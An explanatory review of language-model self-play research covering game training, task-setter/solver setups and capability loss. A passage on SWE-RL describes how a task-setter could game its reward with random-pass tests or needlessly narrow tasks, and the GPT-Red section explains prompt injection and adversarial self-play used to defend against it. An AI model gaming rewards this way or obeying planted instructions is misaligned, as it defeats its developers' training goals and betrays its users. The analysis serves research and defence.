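
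Self-play with language models takes two forms. In one, a single model plays both sides of a text game. It reads the rules and the position, writes some reasoning and ends with a move in a set format. A program carries out each move and rewards the winner. In the other form, one copy of the model sets a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and another copy tries to solve it.

Self-play training needs a reliable way to decide the result. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, found that most research has been limited to mathematics, code and other subjects where a program can check the answer. Using a language model as the judge is riskier. They tested judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. GPT-5.1 chose the better answer 54% of the time without explicit marking criteria and 75% of the time with them.

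### SPIRAL: three games and eight benchmarks

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a trading game called Simple Negotiation. The models received a reward only at the end of each game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training lasted 400 steps, which took about 25 hours on eight GPUs for a model with four billion parameters.

One network plays both sides, but the sides may not have equal chances. The system therefore keeps a running average b of the results for each role in each game, and the model learns from

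A = R − b

where R is the result. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. A draw then counts as −0.4 for the first player and 0.4 for the second. When Liu and colleagues left out this adjustment, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its explanations shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. Self-play can clearly damage abilities outside the game.

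With the adjustment, average scores on eight benchmarks rose for all five models. Six test mathematics, and the other two test science and general knowledge. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

| Starting model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
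| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in following instructions. The last two already had such training and gained far less. Training on Kuhn poker alone, a three-card game, raised the smallest model to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games did.

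Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that never changed. Training against a random player collapsed. Training against another language model, either Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, helped at first and then levelled off. The agent trained against Gemini went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, while the self-play agent won 51 to 52% against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues take these figures as a sign that the Gemini-trained agent was exploiting a fixed opponent while the self-play agent kept learning. But Singh's tile-painting agents also scored a steady 50% against each other as they got worse, so the benchmark scores, which favoured self-play, are better evidence.

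Win rates in unfamiliar games depended heavily on the opponent. In Pig Dice, where players decide when to stop rolling, an agent trained only on negotiation won 1.1% of its games against the agents trained on poker and tic-tac-toe, but 98.6% against Gemini-2.0-Flash.

### MARSHAL: adding a cooperative game

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, replaced the trading game with Mini Hanabi, an eight-card version of Hanabi in which both players score a point for each card they play correctly. They trained Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained in reasoning, on all three games. They then tested it on a harder game related to each: Connect Four, Leduc poker and a larger version of Hanabi.

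On a scale where 100 is perfect play, the agent gained 28.7 points in Leduc poker and 22.9 in the larger Hanabi. But Yuan and colleagues tested Hanabi only by pairing the agent with a copy of itself, not with other agents (cross-play).

An agent trained only on tic-tac-toe and poker scored 24.5 in Mini Hanabi, below the untrained model's 30. Yuan and colleagues attribute the low score to the agent's lack of cooperative practice. That can't be the whole explanation, because an agent trained only on tic-tac-toe scored 50.5 and one trained only on poker scored 45.0, also without cooperative practice. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of the low score.

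Their tests also suggest that self-play can make a model worse at a game it has practised. Moving first in Kuhn poker against an equilibrium player, a model trained with SPIRAL lost 0.301 chips per hand, while the untrained Qwen3-4B lost 0.148 and the MARSHAL agent lost 0.114. A perfect player would lose 0.056.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the agent on mathematics and science questions, first alone and then with other agents in two systems. Agents debate the answer in MAD and cooperate on it in AutoGen.

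| Setting | Average before | Average after | Science questions before | Science questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60.7 | 62.8 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Debate | 72.5 | 76.0 | 37.9 | 45.5 |
| Cooperation | 79.1 | 82.2 | 47.5 | 50.0 |

The science questions come from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions. Working alone, the trained agent answered nine fewer correctly than the untrained model. The drop could be due to chance, although the three agents trained on single games also scored below the untrained model. The first agent improved in debate, so it probably had not lost the knowledge. Some gains are also uncertain because the tests have few questions. In the cooperative system, for example, a 10-point rise on the AIME mathematics competition means three more correct answers out of 30.

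The two projects left many of the models' abilities untested.

| Ability | SPIRAL | MARSHAL |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science and general knowledge | Tested | Tested |
| Unfamiliar games | Tested | Tested |
| Working with other agents | Not tested | Tested in Hanabi, debate and joint problem-solving |
| Working with people or unfamiliar partners in a game | Not tested | Not tested |
| Resisting an adversary trained to beat the agent | Not tested | Not tested |
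| Writing, translation and programming | Not tested | Not tested |
| Refusing harmful requests | Not tested | Not tested |

### Why an evenly matched opponent helps

In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) compared opponents more systematically. Their agent, based on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, played six kinds of game, including Nim, Connect Four and Kuhn poker, in batches of 1,000. Its opponent was a random player, a copy of itself, or a tree-search program set to one of six strengths.

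Each move's score was the share of games that the agent won after making it in that position. The agent then learned to imitate moves that scored above 0.5 and to avoid the others. It won 57% of its practice games against the random player, about half against itself, and between 5% and 35% against the search programs.

Self-play produced the best agent, the widest range of moves, and the most even mix of good and bad moves. Against much stronger opponents, the agent made few winning moves to learn from. Repeating examples from games against the weakest search program to match the amount of self-play data made the agent worse. Repeating them selectively to match the balance of good and bad moves as well lowered its win rate by another three points.

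The agent won 54.8% of its games against GPT-4, a modest standard now. More usefully, the experiment separates two possible benefits of self-play, an opponent that improves during practice and one that is evenly matched. Zhang and colleagues collected the games before they trained the agent, so the opponent did not improve. Self-play still did best, which suggests that part of its advantage comes from the even match. A varied pool of opponents like AlphaStar's might have done better, but the researchers did not test one.

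Yuan and colleagues found that training against a strong fixed opponent can improve an agent's play in one game but weaken it in others. An agent that practised tic-tac-toe against a search program became better at tic-tac-toe than the self-play agent, but worse at Connect Four and Hanabi. An agent that practised Kuhn poker against an equilibrium player lost every game of tic-tac-toe and scored nothing in Hanabi.

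Yuan and colleagues describe the poker result as a collapse in strategy, but the agent may have stopped giving legal answers, since even random legal moves would probably earn an occasional draw at tic-tac-toe. It also got the lowest possible score in Leduc poker, where the permitted answers are "fold", "call" and "raise" instead of Kuhn poker's "pass" and "bet". If it kept answering "pass" or "bet", it would have lost at once, regardless of its skill at poker.

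### Other explanations for the gains

Learning to answer in the right format could also explain much of SPIRAL's improvement. Before training, the base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, while a player choosing at random won 24.5%. The base model probably did worse than random because it made illegal moves or failed to state a move. An instruction-tuned model with no game training averaged 57.6% across six games, almost the same as the 59.5% the base model reached after self-play.

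The benchmarks show a similar pattern. Base models gained 8.0 to 10.5 points, while models already tuned to follow instructions gained 1.4 to 2.0. The smaller gains are probably a better estimate of how much the games improved reasoning, although the tuned models may also have had less room to improve.

In MARSHAL, the agent working alone improved mostly on one benchmark, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions called AQUA. Its AQUA score rose from 39.8 to 52.0, while its total gain across all seven benchmarks was 14.4 points. Yet the untrained model scored 80.7 on AQUA in debate, where different software marked the answers. Debate may help, but a doubled score suggests that the model working alone often reached the right answer and failed to present it in a form the software accepted.

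Liu and colleagues argue against this explanation. They note that agents trained to play against Gemini or to imitate expert games also learn the format, yet improved less than the self-play agent. This is reasonable evidence that self-play taught something more. But the agent facing Gemini lost all its early games, so it had few successes to learn from. Zhang and colleagues' agent had the same problem against strong search programs. Imitation alone also produced more than half of the smallest model's gain.

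Longer reasoning is a less likely cause. SPIRAL's responses stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters while scores on general reasoning rose from 40% to 47%. Yuan and colleagues rewarded short responses. When they removed that reward from an agent trained on tic-tac-toe, its average response grew from 1,700 to 1,954 tokens (pieces of words), and its Mini Hanabi score fell from 50.5 to 38.2. It lost 20% of its Mini Hanabi games by exceeding the length limit, compared with 10% when short responses were rewarded. Some of the improvement in Hanabi may therefore have come from finishing answers in time.

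Liu and colleagues also looked for habits of reasoning that carried over from the games, using GPT-4.1 to label 290 game records and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the self-play model worked through separate cases in 72% of the game records and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the solutions. These results fit their explanation, but working through cases is also common in mathematics, so its frequency doesn't show that the model learned it from games.

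Some transfer from games to reasoning is plausible, but probably much less than 10 points. Researchers could test this directly by training one group of base models with a reward for legal moves alone and another with a reward for winning, then comparing their benchmark scores.

More recent work tries to make transfer more likely or measure it better. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that rewards for winning teach tricks that work only in one game. Its method gives extra weight to games in which the model's reasoning would also apply elsewhere, and it reports improvements in mathematics, general reasoning and programming. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) first trains a conventional game-playing program by self-play, then trains a language model on its moves. The program can also score every legal move in a position the language model faced, so researchers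 can judge the model's choices separately from the game's result.

### A task-setter that teaches nothing

When one copy of a model sets tasks for another, the setter's reward has to encourage useful tasks. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model as both setter and solver. The setter breaks a working program and removes some of the tests that would reveal the fault. The solver receives the removed tests and has to make the program pass them.

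The solver earns 1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise. The setter's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, usually out of eight. An invalid task earns −1, and a task that the solver always or never completes earns −0.8. For anything in between, the setter earns

1 − 1.8s

so it does best with a task that is hard but possible. One success in eight earns 0.775, for example, and four earn 0.1.

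The setter cannot aim for exactly one success, because a task that hard will often produce none. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the setter's average reward for a valid task is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)^8

which is highest, at about 0.37, when p is roughly 0.26. Wei and colleagues point out that a clever setter could reach its best success rate without teaching the solver anything. It could write a test that passes at random 26% of the time, whatever the solver does. Even with a ban on random tests, it could hide a similar fault in code too tangled for the solver to understand.

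A setter could also keep to one narrow kind of task. If the solver finds long multiplication difficult, the setter can add more digits each time the solver improves, bringing the solver's success rate back to 26%. The setter then gets its best reward indefinitely, while the solver practises nothing but multiplication. In a zero-sum game like chess, a stronger opponent forces a player to improve, but here a setter that played its role perfectly could stop the solver from learning anything else.

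This argument describes what an ideal setter could do. Over the experiment's 150 training steps, the solver improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software problems. It also beat a model trained on human-written problems and tests. A simpler reward that ignored the solver's success rate worked almost as well, so the setter probably learned little about controlling difficulty and was far from the ideal strategy.

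In one comparison, the setter produced narrow tasks when given only a basic instruction to add bugs. It mostly made trivial changes to single lines, and the solver learned less. Instructions to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes worked better. Wei and colleagues recommend basing tasks on varied real programs and keeping the setter close to its original instructions. They also advise against using self-play alone to improve a model's language, because two copies could drift into wording that people don't understand. Cicero's developers limited a similar drift in its moves by keeping them close to human play.

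### Many defenders for one attacker

A lack of variety was also a problem in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which used self-play to protect OpenAI's models from prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, to make the model disobey its user or developer. One model learned to attack while others learned to resist and still finish their original tasks.

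In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues then used many defenders with different strengths, so the attacker had to find each one's weakness. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests the attacker had learned to adapt.

OpenAI used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6. On types of attack and tasks left out of its training, the model's resistance rose above 50% in every group and reached 89% in the best. In a separate exercise, fewer than 4% of attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded, a lower rate than for any earlier model tested. It also resisted every attack in a collection written by people in 2025, once one marking error was corrected.

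These are large improvements on tests that training did not include. But GPT-Red, the attacker in the exercise, had also supplied training data, and the human attacks were a fixed collection. KataGo also stopped the attacks it had trained on, but then lost to newly trained adversaries. The equivalent test would be to freeze GPT-5.6 and train a new attacker against it.

### Abilities lost during training

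*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a growing body of research showing that a model can lose other abilities while the score it trains on keeps rising. In one example, models trained on their own most common answers learned to ignore the question and give the same answer every time. This research covers more than game self-play, but the cause could be similar, since rewarding only one result provides no incentive to preserve other abilities. Wei and colleagues observed such a loss directly in a model that became worse at fixing bugs after it was trained only to create them.

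More training does not always improve even the target ability. Yu and colleagues describe two mathematics models that repeatedly trained on their own answers. In three rounds, the smaller model's score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds helped little or made the models worse.

Average scores can hide losses, so *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports retention, the share of answers correct before training that are still correct afterwards. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before training and 80 afterwards, but 20 of the original 80 are now wrong. Its accuracy is unchanged, but its retention is only 75%. Measuring retention on MARSHAL's science questions would show whether the agent lost nine answers or lost many more and gained others.

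*CapTrack* (2026) tests many abilities separately, including how completely a model answers a question. After fine-tuning on legal material, completeness fell by 14.1% in Llama models and 18.5% in Gemma models, but by only 0.9% in Qwen models. This fine-tuning did not use self-play, but most of the game experiments used Qwen models, so their results may underestimate how much ability other models would lose.

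A model can score lower on a test and still have the ability being tested. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), all twelve models fine-tuned to reason in Greek seemed to lose three points on common-sense questions. Further checks showed that they still had the ability but expressed it differently in long answers. Researchers could run the same kind of check on the poker agent that failed at every other game, by giving it a list of legal moves and comparing the probabilities it assigns to them.

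Real forgetting is often preventable. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) traces it to models drifting away from the text they first learned from, and finds that mixing similar text into training greatly reduces it. The model can write this text itself. Most of the paper's experiments used very small models. SPIRAL has no penalty for drifting from the starting model. MARSHAL has one, but applies it only to what the model writes during games, so it may not protect abilities that the games never use.
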